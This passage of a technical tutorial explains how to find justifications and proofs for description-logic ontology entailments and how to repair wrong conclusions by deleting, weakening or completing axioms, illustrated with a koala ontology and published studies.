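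Dependencies don't indicate causes either. The atom {A2, A3, A4} depends on {A5}, which means only that every ⊥-module containing A2, A3 and A4 also contains A5. Deleting A5 doesn't remove the conclusions that marsupials and koalas eat food, because A4 is enough for both.

Atoms can still rule out axioms. Every justification lies within the module for the conclusion's names, so an atom outside that module cannot have contributed. For the conclusion about koalas and food, this excludes {A6} with ⊥-modules, and both {A3} and {A6} with nested modules. But the remaining atoms don't show that A4 is an alternative to A2 and A5 together, which an editor needs to know to remove the conclusion.

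## Finding the axioms behind an entailment

To learn that A4 is an alternative to A2 and A5 together, someone editing the ontology needs the conclusion's justifications, which are the minimal sets of axioms that entail it. Protégé, a popular ontology editor, has been able to compute justifications since 2008 (Alrabbaa, Baader and colleagues, *Evonne*, 2022). The simplest methods, called black-box methods, use a reasoner only to check whether a set of axioms entails the conclusion, so they work with any reasoner.

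### Finding one justification

A basic black-box search has three steps:

1. **Extract.** Extract the module for the names in the conclusion.
2. **Test.** Remove one axiom and ask the reasoner whether the remaining axioms still entail the conclusion. If they do, leave the axiom out. If they don't, put it back.
3. **Repeat.** Stop after testing every axiom once.

For Koala ⊑ ∃eats.Food, the ⊥-module contains A1 to A5. Testing them in numerical order gives {A1, A4}:

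| Axiom tested | Axioms that remain | Does the conclusion follow? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | A2, A3, A4, A5 | No | Keep A1 |
| A2 | A1, A3, A4, A5 | Yes | Drop A2 |
| A3 | A1, A4, A5 | Yes | Drop A3 |
| A4 | A1, A5 | No | Keep A4 |
| A5 | A1, A4 | Yes | Drop A5 |

If the program tests A4 first, the conclusion still follows without it because A2 and A5 are present, so the program drops A4. It then has to keep both A2 and A5, and returns {A1, A2, A5}. This happens in the third of all orders where A4 comes before both A2 and A5. Neither result shows that a second justification exists.

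One pass is enough because entailment is monotonic. If the conclusion does not follow from A2 to A5 together, it does not follow from any subset of them either. So an axiom that the program keeps is still needed after the program drops others.

The first step is safe because a locality-based module contains every justification of the conclusion. It can also save a lot of work. If the module has 1% as many axioms as the ontology, the search needs 1% as many checks, and each check involves far fewer axioms.

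QuickXPlain, an algorithm that Ulrich Junker published in 2004, reduces the number of checks further by testing many axioms at once. *Understanding the QuickXPlain Algorithm* (Rodler, 2020) explains how it works and proves it correct. The algorithm splits the axioms into two halves. If the first half alone entails the conclusion, one check is enough to discard the second half. Otherwise, the algorithm keeps the first half in place and uses the same method to search the second half for the axioms that are also needed. It then keeps only those axioms from the second half and searches the first half for the ones needed alongside them.

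According to *Interactive ontology debugging* (2011), the number of checks is at most

2k(log₂(s/k) + 1)

where s is the number of axioms and k is the number in the justification. To find a justification of three axioms in an ontology of 9,629, QuickXPlain needs at most about 76 checks, while testing one axiom at a time takes 9,629. At 0.2 seconds per check, the upper limit in that paper's test ontologies, this is the difference between 15 seconds and 32 minutes. With a module of 200 axioms, the numbers of checks are 42 and 200. The advantage disappears if the justification contains most of the axioms. When s = k, the formula gives 2s checks, twice as many as testing one at a time.

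### Finding every justification

A second justification must lack at least one axiom from the first, since otherwise it would contain all of the first and not be minimal. To find others, a program can therefore remove each axiom of a known justification in turn and search again. These searches form a hitting-set tree, which Raymond Reiter introduced in 1987 to diagnose faulty systems such as electronic circuits.

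Each node of the tree stands for a set of removed axioms. Rodler (2020), in *DynamicHS*, describes how a program processes a node:

1. **Close.** Stop if the removed axioms include a smaller set whose removal is already known to eliminate the conclusion, or if another branch has removed exactly the same axioms.
2. **Reuse.** If a known justification contains none of the removed axioms, assign it to the node without a new search.
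3. **Search.** Otherwise, look for a justification among the remaining axioms. If there is none, the branch is complete.
4. **Branch.** If the node has a justification, create a new branch for each axiom in it and remove that axiom too.

Suppose the first search for the koala conclusion returns {A1, A2, A5}. This set is the root of the tree, which has one branch for each of its three axioms:

| Axioms removed | Result |
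|---|---|
| None | A search finds {A1, A2, A5} |
| A1 | The conclusion no longer follows |
| A2 | A search finds {A1, A4} |
| A5 | Reuse {A1, A4} |
| A2 and A1 | Close, because removing A1 is enough |
| A2 and A4 | The conclusion no longer follows |
| A5 and A1 | Close, because removing A1 is enough |
| A5 and A4 | The conclusion no longer follows |

If the first search returns {A1, A4} instead, the tree has six nodes rather than eight but contains the same two justifications. The complete branches also give the minimal sets of axioms whose removal eliminates the conclusion: {A1}, {A2, A4} and {A4, A5}. An editor can use these sets to choose a repair.

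A finished tree contains every justification. Suppose it missed one, J. The justification at the root must contain an axiom outside J, because otherwise J would not be minimal. The branch that removes this axiom keeps all of J, so the same argument applies at the next node, and repeating it gives a path that never removes any part of J. (If the path closes because another branch has removed the same axioms, we can continue on that branch.) Each step removes another axiom, so the path must eventually end. But it can end only where the conclusion no longer follows, and J still entails the conclusion. This contradiction means J must appear in the tree.

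Reiter's paper had no formal proof, and his algorithm contained a serious error that Russell Greiner and colleagues later corrected. The error doesn't arise if every set assigned to a node is minimal, as it is here.

The tree can be far larger than the list of justifications. Suppose an ontology has 20 classes, C1 to C20, and states for each one that every koala belongs to it and that all its members eat some food. The conclusion that koalas eat food then has 20 justifications of two axioms each. The program can find all of them along one path through the tree, but to confirm that there are no others, it has to complete a branch for each of the 2²⁰ (about a million) ways of removing one axiom from each pair.

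The tree also changes if the editor discovers during debugging that the ontology must not entail another statement. Programs usually discard the old tree and build a new one, but Rodler's DynamicHS updates the old tree. In tests on 20 faulty knowledge bases, it was faster in 96% of debugging sessions, and in most settings it saved a substantial part of the computing time (median 52%).

### How many justifications there can be

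Even a small ontology can have too many justifications to list. Take the classes C0 to C10, and connect each one to the next by two routes. For the first step, the axioms are:

- Every C0 is a P1, and every P1 is a C1.
- Every C0 is a Q1, and every Q1 is a C1.

Ten such steps take 40 axioms. To show that every C0 is a C10, a justification needs one of the two routes at each step, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 justifications. With 20 steps and 80 axioms, there are more than a million. Any method that lists them all takes exponential time.

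A single justification is much easier to find. For the description logic EL, a program can find one in polynomial time, but *Finding Small Proofs for Description Logic Entailments* (Alrabbaa, Baader et al., 2020) notes that deciding whether there is a justification with at most a given number of axioms is NP-complete. The difficulty comes from axioms that combine conditions with "and". If every axiom has the form "every A is a B", the smallest justification is the shortest route from one class to another, which is easy to find. In general, the first justification a tool displays may have more axioms than the smallest one.

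### Tracking axioms inside the reasoner

Glass-box methods modify the reasoner so that it records which axioms it uses. One way is to attach a label to every statement the reasoner derives, listing the minimal sets of axioms that lead to it. For the koala ontology, the labels include these:

| Statement | Label |
|---|---|
| Koala ⊑ Marsupial | {A1} |
| Koala ⊑ Animal | {A1, A2} |
| Koala ⊑ ∃eats.Food | {A1, A4} and {A1, A2, A5} |

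An ordinary reasoner does not need to derive the last statement again after reaching it through A4, but a reasoner with labels must continue in order to find the derivation through A2 and A5. Whenever it finds a new derivation, it adds the new set of axioms to the label and deletes any sets that are no longer minimal.

*Repairing Description Logic Ontologies by Weakening Axioms* (Baader, Kriegel and colleagues, 2018) compares the efficiency of black-box and glass-box methods. Black-box methods can use existing, highly optimised reasoners but may have to call them an exponential number of times. Glass-box methods find all justifications in one run, but the modified reasoner is usually less efficient, and that run can also take exponential time. In the ten-step example, the label for "every C0 is a C10" contains 1,024 sets.

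A program can also combine the two approaches. Some reasoners record only the axioms they used in a single derivation. These axioms are enough for the conclusion, but some may be unnecessary. A black-box search can then start from this set, which is often much smaller than the module, and remove the unnecessary axioms.

### Axioms that are only partly needed

A justification consists of whole axioms, even if the conclusion depends on only part of one. Baader and colleagues give an example with two axioms:

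- Every professor is employed by a university and enrolled at a university.
- Everyone enrolled at a university is a student.

Together, the two axioms entail that every professor is a student. Both are necessary, so they form a justification, but the conclusion doesn't depend on the employment of professors. Deleting the first axiom would remove a correct fact along with the mistake.

A laconic justification has no such superfluous parts. Here, the first axiom would become "every professor is enrolled at a university", which the ontology entails but does not include as a separate axiom.

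Splitting axioms at "and" before searching for justifications is enough in this case, but not in general. For example, "every koala eats some leaf that is green" entails both "every koala eats some leaf" and "every koala eats something green", but the two together are weaker than the original because the leaf and the green thing could be different. The program therefore also has to keep the original axiom and prefer a weaker version wherever one is enough.

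Superfluous parts can also hide a second reason for a conclusion. Suppose an editor merges A2 and A4 into one axiom, M: "every marsupial is an animal that eats some food". {A1, M} is then the only justification for the conclusion that koalas eat food. Deriving the conclusion through A5 also requires A1 and M, so {A1, M, A5} is not minimal and A5 appears in no justification. But if the editor removes "that eats some food" from M, the conclusion still follows, because koalas are still animals and, by A5, all animals eat food. Splitting M into A2 and A4 gives a separate justification for each reason.

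### Proofs

A justification also leaves out the steps between the axioms and the conclusion. These three axioms entail that there are no koalas:

- Every koala eats something.
- Koalas eat only things that are both leaves and meat.
- Nothing is both a leaf and meat.

The first two axioms imply the missing step, that every koala eats something that is both a leaf and meat. By the third axiom, nothing is both a leaf and meat, so there can't be any koalas. A proof includes such intermediate statements. It is usually a tree that starts from axioms and ends at the conclusion, and each statement that isn't an axiom follows from the ones immediately before it. A justification is in effect a proof with a single step.

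A reasoner that applies inference rules can supply the steps of a proof, but different rules can lead to different proofs of the same conclusion. *The Shape of EL Proofs* (Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2025) compares three sets of rules for logics based on EL. Suppose the axioms state that every koala is a marsupial, every marsupial is an animal and every animal is an organism. The rules of ELK, a fast reasoner for such logics, extend a chain by one axiom at a time, so they first derive that every koala is an animal. Another set of rules can also join two derived statements, so it could start by deriving that every marsupial is an organism.

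Both proofs contain five statements, and the longest path in each is two steps. The number of statements matters most to someone who has to read the whole proof. An editor looking for a mistake may follow only the most suspicious branch, so the length of the longest path matters more. The 2025 study also measures how many intermediate statements a reader has to remember at once when the proof is written out from top to bottom.

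*Finding Small Proofs for Description Logic Entailments* shows that finding a proof with as few statements as possible is NP-complete if the proof can derive a statement once and use it several times, even when the reasoner supplies only a modest number of possible steps. If the proof has to repeat the derivation for each use, a method similar to those for finding the shortest route on a map can solve the problem efficiently.

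*On the Eve of True Explainability for OWL Ontologies* (Alrabbaa, Borgwardt et al., 2022) generates proofs for more expressive logics by eliminating one name at a time. Starting from {A1, A2, A5}, for example, the program could eliminate Animal from A2 and A5 to get "every marsupial eats some food". Eliminating Marsupial from this statement and A1 then gives the conclusion about koalas.

They compared these elimination proofs with more detailed ones on 327 conclusions from biomedical ontologies. The program generated elimination proofs for 325 conclusions within five minutes each, but ran out of time on 24 when generating detailed ones. To record every step, the researchers had to switch off the program's optimisations, a drawback typical of glass-box methods. On average, the detailed proofs were 90% larger and their steps were 10% simpler.

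A proof can also leave out steps that the reader already knows. Evonne, a program for displaying proofs, lets users list familiar terms and hides the derivation of any statement that contains only those terms. Alrabbaa and colleagues tested this on 2,000 conclusions from SNOMED CT, a large medical ontology, using published term lists for groups such as family doctors. The proof became shorter in 770 cases. In 91 of these, only the conclusion remained, because all its terms were on the list. The test included only cases with at least five familiar terms, so the benefit would probably be smaller for conclusions in general.

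### How people read justifications and proofs

Readers can misunderstand a justification even if it is correct and minimal. "Koalas eat only leaves" doesn't entail that koalas eat any leaves, because it is also true of a koala that eats nothing. Someone who overlooks this may think "every koala eats something" is unnecessary in the example about leaves and meat, but without that axiom koalas could exist as long as they ate nothing. *Making Sense of Description Logics* investigates people's difficulties with such statements, including ones that combine "some" or "only" with negation, and relates these difficulties to psychological theories of reasoning.

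The evidence that justifications help people is limited. *Are Query-Based Ontology Debuggers Really Helping Knowledge Engineers?* (Rodler, Jannach and colleagues, 2019) reviews two small studies. In one, 12 students debugged ontologies with a tool that could display justifications. The results suggested that justifications were essential for finding the faults, but the study had too few participants to establish statistical significance. In the other, 14 undergraduates found some justifications easy and others hard, but the sample was too small to explain the difference.

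Larger studies have tested proofs. For *In the Head of the Beholder*, Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues first interviewed 16 students about four proofs of surprising medical conclusions, such as that amputating a finger counts as amputating the hand. The students rated short proofs as easier than long ones, whether they were trees or text, and their experience with logic made no measurable difference. Three online studies followed, with between 101 and 173 participants each. Across the series, most people preferred short trees, but these did not improve measured understanding. In one online study, scores on a general reasoning test explained 30% of the variation in performance on the logic tasks.

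The online studies used nonsense words or letters instead of medical terms, because some students in the interviews had recognised an implausible axiom without reading the proof. This made the test of logical understanding fairer but less like ordinary debugging. An editor who knows the subject can also recognise an implausible axiom without a proof, so a justification may be all they need.

Experienced users also disagree about how detailed a proof should be. In *On the Eve of True Explainability for OWL Ontologies*, Alrabbaa and colleagues interviewed ten people who often work with description logics. The participants compared two proofs that a pizza ontology implies spicy ice cream cannot exist. Seven found the steps in ELK's proof easier to understand, two preferred the steps in a short elimination proof, and one saw no difference. But some rejected the general idea that a long proof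 with simple steps is easier to understand than a short one with harder steps, mainly because a short proof gives a better overview.

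## Repairing an ontology that entails something wrong

An ontology entails a conclusion as long as at least one of the conclusion's justifications is intact, so an editor who wants to remove the conclusion must delete at least one axiom from every justification. This is also sufficient, because if the remaining axioms still entailed the conclusion, some minimal set of them that entails it would be a justification the editor had missed. Edits to a neural network have no comparable guarantee of removing an unwanted output.

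### Three ways to remove one conclusion

Suppose "every koala eats some food" were a mistake. Its justifications are {A1, A4} and {A1, A2, A5}, so there are three minimal deletions:

| Axioms deleted | Other conclusions lost | What the ontology still entails about koalas |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Koalas are marsupials; koalas are animals; koalas have pouches | Nothing |
| A2 and A4 | Marsupials are animals; marsupials eat food; koalas are animals | They are marsupials and have pouches |
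| A4 and A5 | Marsupials eat food; animals eat food | They are marsupials and animals, and have pouches |

Deleting A1 changes the fewest axioms, but it also removes three other conclusions and leaves nothing about koalas. Deleting A4 and A5 removes only two other conclusions, so the smallest deletion does not always preserve the most.

There can also be very many minimal deletions. The earlier example, with 20 separate justifications of two axioms each, has about a million.

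### Which axiom is false

True axioms cannot entail a false conclusion, so every justification of a false conclusion contains at least one false axiom. A reasoner cannot determine which axioms are false, because it only works out which statements follow from others. Zendron and Peñaloza (2025), in *Guiding Interactive Ontology Repair Through Prolific and Relevant Axioms*, argue that only someone who knows the subject can judge whether an ontology describes it correctly. For example, SNOMED CT once entailed that amputating a finger counts as amputating the hand, and rejecting that conclusion takes medical knowledge.

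The right repair for the koala ontology depends on what its names mean. If Koala means a soft toy in a shop's catalogue, A1 is false. Deleting it is correct, and the three other conclusions lost with it were also false. If Koala means the animal but Food means only the pet food that the shop sells, A4 and A5 are false and should be deleted. The axioms and justifications are the same in both cases, so they can't determine which repair is right. A1's high Shapley value can't either, because it measures how much A1 contributes to the conclusion, not how likely A1 is to be false.

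*Completing and Debugging Ontologies* (Lambrix, 2019) warns that purely logical systems may prefer a repair that is wrong about the subject to one that is right. Its definition of a repair includes an expert. A repair may delete only axioms the expert calls false and add only axioms the expert calls true.

A minimal deletion can also leave false axioms behind. Li and Lambrix tested this on Mini-GALEN, a medical ontology with nine classes, in *Repairing EL⊥ Ontologies Using Debugging, Weakening and Completing*. The justifications for two wrong conclusions contained four false axioms. Checking every axiom found all four, but stopping at the first false axiom in each justification found only three.

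If an expert rejects a conclusion but approves every axiom in one of its justifications, at least one of those answers must be wrong. A program can detect this and ask the expert again, but a reviewer of Li and Lambrix's manuscript tried such a case in their Protégé plugin and reported that it did not warn that the ontology was still unrepaired.

### Narrowing the choice

An expert can't compare a million repairs, so Zendron and Peñaloza propose showing one justification at a time and asking which axiom is wrong. The expert first names some conclusions that the repair must keep, and the program protects axioms that entail them. For example, if koalas must still have pouches, the program protects A1, because that conclusion depends on A1 and A3. This leaves two possible deletions, {A2, A4} and {A4, A5}. If koalas must also remain animals, the program protects A2 as well, and only {A4, A5}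 is left. The method assumes that the expert's requests are correct. In the soft toy example, asking to keep the pouches would protect the false axiom.

The program can also protect axioms on which many conclusions depend. Zendron and Peñaloza define an axiom's prolificacy as

P(axiom) = conclusions of the whole ontology − conclusions without the axiom

Prolificacy counts only simple conclusions, such as "every A is a B", because the total would otherwise be infinite. Other things being equal, the method suggests deleting the axiom with the lowest prolificacy.

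This rule can select the wrong axiom. Take an ontology with three axioms:

- Every bat is a flying animal.
- Every flying animal is a bird.
- Every bird is an egg-layer.

The unwanted conclusion is that every bat is a bird. The ontology entails six simple statements, including its own axioms. Removing the axiom about bats leaves three of them, and removing the axiom about flying animals leaves two, so their prolificacies, the number of statements lost, are 3 and 4. Under the rule, the axiom with the lower prolificacy is deleted, which here is the true axiom about bats. The false axiom scores higher partly because it leads to more false conclusions. Zendron and Peñaloza acknowledge that their measure can lead to an incorrect repair, but argue that people examine central axioms more closely, which makes errors in them less likely. They ran no experiments to test this.

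Preserving as much as possible is also a principle of belief revision, the theory of how to change one's beliefs rationally. *From Doyle to AGM* (2026), a survey of that field, describes recent work that formally connects ontology repair with rules for giving up a belief.

An editor may also trust some axioms more than others. Baader and colleagues divide an ontology into a fixed part and a part that the repair may change. The fixed part might be carefully written definitions, and the rest data that a program extracted from unreliable sources. In the koala ontology, putting A1, A2 and A3 in the fixed part leaves {A4, A5} as the only set to delete. Putting A1 and A4 in the fixed part makes repair impossible, because those two axioms entail the wrong conclusion by themselves, so at least one of them must be false.

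When an ontology has many faults, it helps to start with those that cause others. Suppose someone adds "no marsupial is an animal" to the koala ontology. Together with A2, this implies that there are no marsupials, and A1 then implies that there are no koalas. An editor who starts with Koala might delete A1, which leaves Marsupial unrepaired. Starting with Marsupial and deleting the new axiom repairs both classes. The order matters in practice because a reasoner can return a long list of classes that cannot have members, and Lambrix cites a count of 144 in the Tambis ontology. The editor should run the reasoner again after each repair, since a class further down the list may have a separate fault.

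### Replacing an axiom with a weaker one

If only part of an axiom is wrong, deleting all of it can also remove something true. In the earlier example from Baader and colleagues, the axiom that every professor is employed by a university and enrolled at one led to the conclusion that professors are students. Replacing the axiom with "every professor is employed by a university" removes the mistake and keeps the true part.

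An editor can repair the ontology by weakening an axiom. One axiom is weaker than another if it entails only some of the statements the other entails. To weaken "every C is a D", an editor can make C more specific or D more general. Deleting the axiom is the extreme case, equivalent to replacing it with a statement that is always true.

Logic alone doesn't determine which axiom to weaken either. An editor could weaken the other axiom in the example, "everyone enrolled at a university is a student", to "everyone enrolled at a university is a person". Professors would no longer count as students, but the ontology would still state that they are enrolled, and it would lose a true statement about students.

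Weakening one axiom in every justification may not remove the conclusion. This happens when the combined axiom M, "every marsupial is an animal that eats some food", replaces A2 and A4. Removing "that eats some food" from M breaks the only justification, but the conclusion still follows through A5. The editor needs a second round to weaken A5, for example to "every animal eats something". The ontology then entails that koalas eat something, but not that they eat food.

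Deletion never needs a second round, because every justification that remains was already in the original ontology. Weakening can need one, because a weakened axiom is new and can belong to a new justification. Baader and colleagues point out that an earlier published method overlooked these new justifications and so did not always produce a repair.

They also prove that the process ends. Each axiom has a number, which its weakened versions keep. Weakening never makes a set of numbered axioms entail the conclusion if it didn't before, and in each round at least one set that entailed the conclusion no longer does. With n axioms there are 2ⁿ sets, so there are at most 2ⁿ rounds. If each weakening only removes parts of an axiom, the number of rounds can't exceed the total number of parts.

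However, there may be no best repair. Suppose an ontology about descent has two fixed axioms: every human has a human parent, and anything with a human parent is human. It also states that Ada is human, which is wrong because Ada is a horse. An editor could weaken this statement to "Ada has a parent", but "Ada has a parent who has a parent" would preserve more, and each longer finite chain of parents would preserve more still. By contrast, if the editor can only delete axioms, there is always a repair where restoring any deleted axiom would bring the mistake back.

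### How much weakening preserves

Troquard, Confalonieri and colleagues (2017), in *Repairing Ontologies via Axiom Weakening*, compared weakening with deletion on ten BioPortal ontologies averaging 105 axioms. They added random axioms until each ontology contradicted itself, then repaired it with two programs. One program repeatedly chose a suspicious axiom and deleted it until the contradiction was gone. The other did the same but replaced the axiom with a randomly chosen weaker version instead of deleting it.

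To find weaker versions, the program needed information about which classes are more general than others. A contradictory ontology can't provide this information, because it entails that every class is a subclass of every other. The program therefore used the class hierarchy of the original ontology.

To compare two repairs, Troquard and colleagues looked at statements of the form "every A is a B", where A and B are class names. If p of these statements follow only from the weakened ontology and q follow only from the one with deletions, the score is

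p / (p + q)

A score above 0.5 favours weakening, and the score is 0.5 if both repairs entail the same statements. For example, if weakening preserves six statements that deletion loses, and deletion preserves two that weakening loses, the score is 6/(6 + 2) = 0.75.

The comparison was run 100 times per ontology with each of two ways of choosing axioms. When the programs sampled minimal contradictory sets and chose an axiom that appeared in the most sets, the average score was between 0.67 and 0.82, significantly above 0.5 for all ten ontologies. When they chose axioms at random, the averages were between 0.55 and 0.69, not all significantly above 0.5. For a vocabulary of taxonomic ranks, sampling raised the average from 0.56 to 0.82. Weakening is therefore most useful when the program can first locate the axioms that cause the problem.

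With sampling, deletion must have preserved more than weakening did in some runs for every ontology. The standard deviations of the scores were between 0.27 and 0.41, but they could not have been much above 0.25 if all the scores for an ontology had been between 0.5 and 1.

The score is also a limited measure of quality. It would be 0.75 whether the two repairs differed by eight statements or by 800, and it ignores statements about properties, such as what koalas eat. More importantly, it counts false statements as well as true ones. The added axioms were random, so some of the statements that weakening preserved may have been false. The experiment shows that weakening usually keeps more conclusions, but not that it leaves the ontology more accurate.

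*Making Axiom Weakening Work in SROIQ* (Bernard, Kutz and Troquard, 2023) extends the method to the logic of OWL 2 DL, the most expressive version of OWL for which reasoners can always decide what follows. This logic restricts how axioms about properties can be combined, so the new method avoids weaker axioms that would break those restrictions. In the paper's experiments, weakening could again preserve significantly more than deletion. The paper's authors also released a Protégé plugin that can weaken single axioms or repair a whole ontology.

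Splitting axioms before the repair can have much the same effect as weakening them. Zendron and Peñaloza note that once a program has split an ontology into very simple axioms, weakening those axioms preserves little more than deleting them would.

### Adding knowledge during a repair

A weakened axiom may be true but less informative than it could be. Li and Lambrix therefore follow weakening with completing, in which they look for a stronger true axiom that entails the weakened one. Mini-GALEN contained the false axiom "every inflammation process is a granuloma process". Their program weakened this to "every inflammation process is a non-normal process". It then found "every inflammation process is a pathological process", which entails the weaker axiom because pathological processes are non-normal. An expert has to confirm that each new axiom is true, since logic alone isn't enough to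 establish this.

Li and Lambrix introduced errors into six ontologies with between 9 and 3,304 classes, then compared ways of combining these steps to repair them. More complete repairs generally required more checking. On Mini-GALEN, one procedure added new axioms only at the end, and another added them as soon as the expert confirmed them. With the second, the expert had to check 12 candidates instead of 6 during weakening, and do three times as much checking during completing. Only the second procedure found the stronger axiom about inflammation.

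*Consistency Is Not Coherence* (2026) uses weakening and completing to repair the links between two ontologies used in defence. The method considers a link's direction as well as whether to keep or delete it, because "every A is a B" may be safe where "A and B are the same" is not. It gives a counterexample for every link it rejects, so the results also document where the two ontologies disagree.

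### Using an ontology before its repair

When someone needs answers before an expert has chosen a repair, one option is to reason over all possible repairs. *Why not?* (2025) describes several ways of doing this for contradictory data. A brave method accepts any conclusion that holds in at least one repair, while a more cautious one accepts only conclusions that hold in all of them.

The same idea works for the three minimal deletions in the koala ontology. The cautious method still accepts that marsupials have pouches and that granite is rock, but nothing about koalas. The brave method accepts that koalas are animals, which holds after deleting A4 and A5, and that animals eat food, which holds after either of the other deletions. Together, these two answers entail the unwanted conclusion that koalas eat food.
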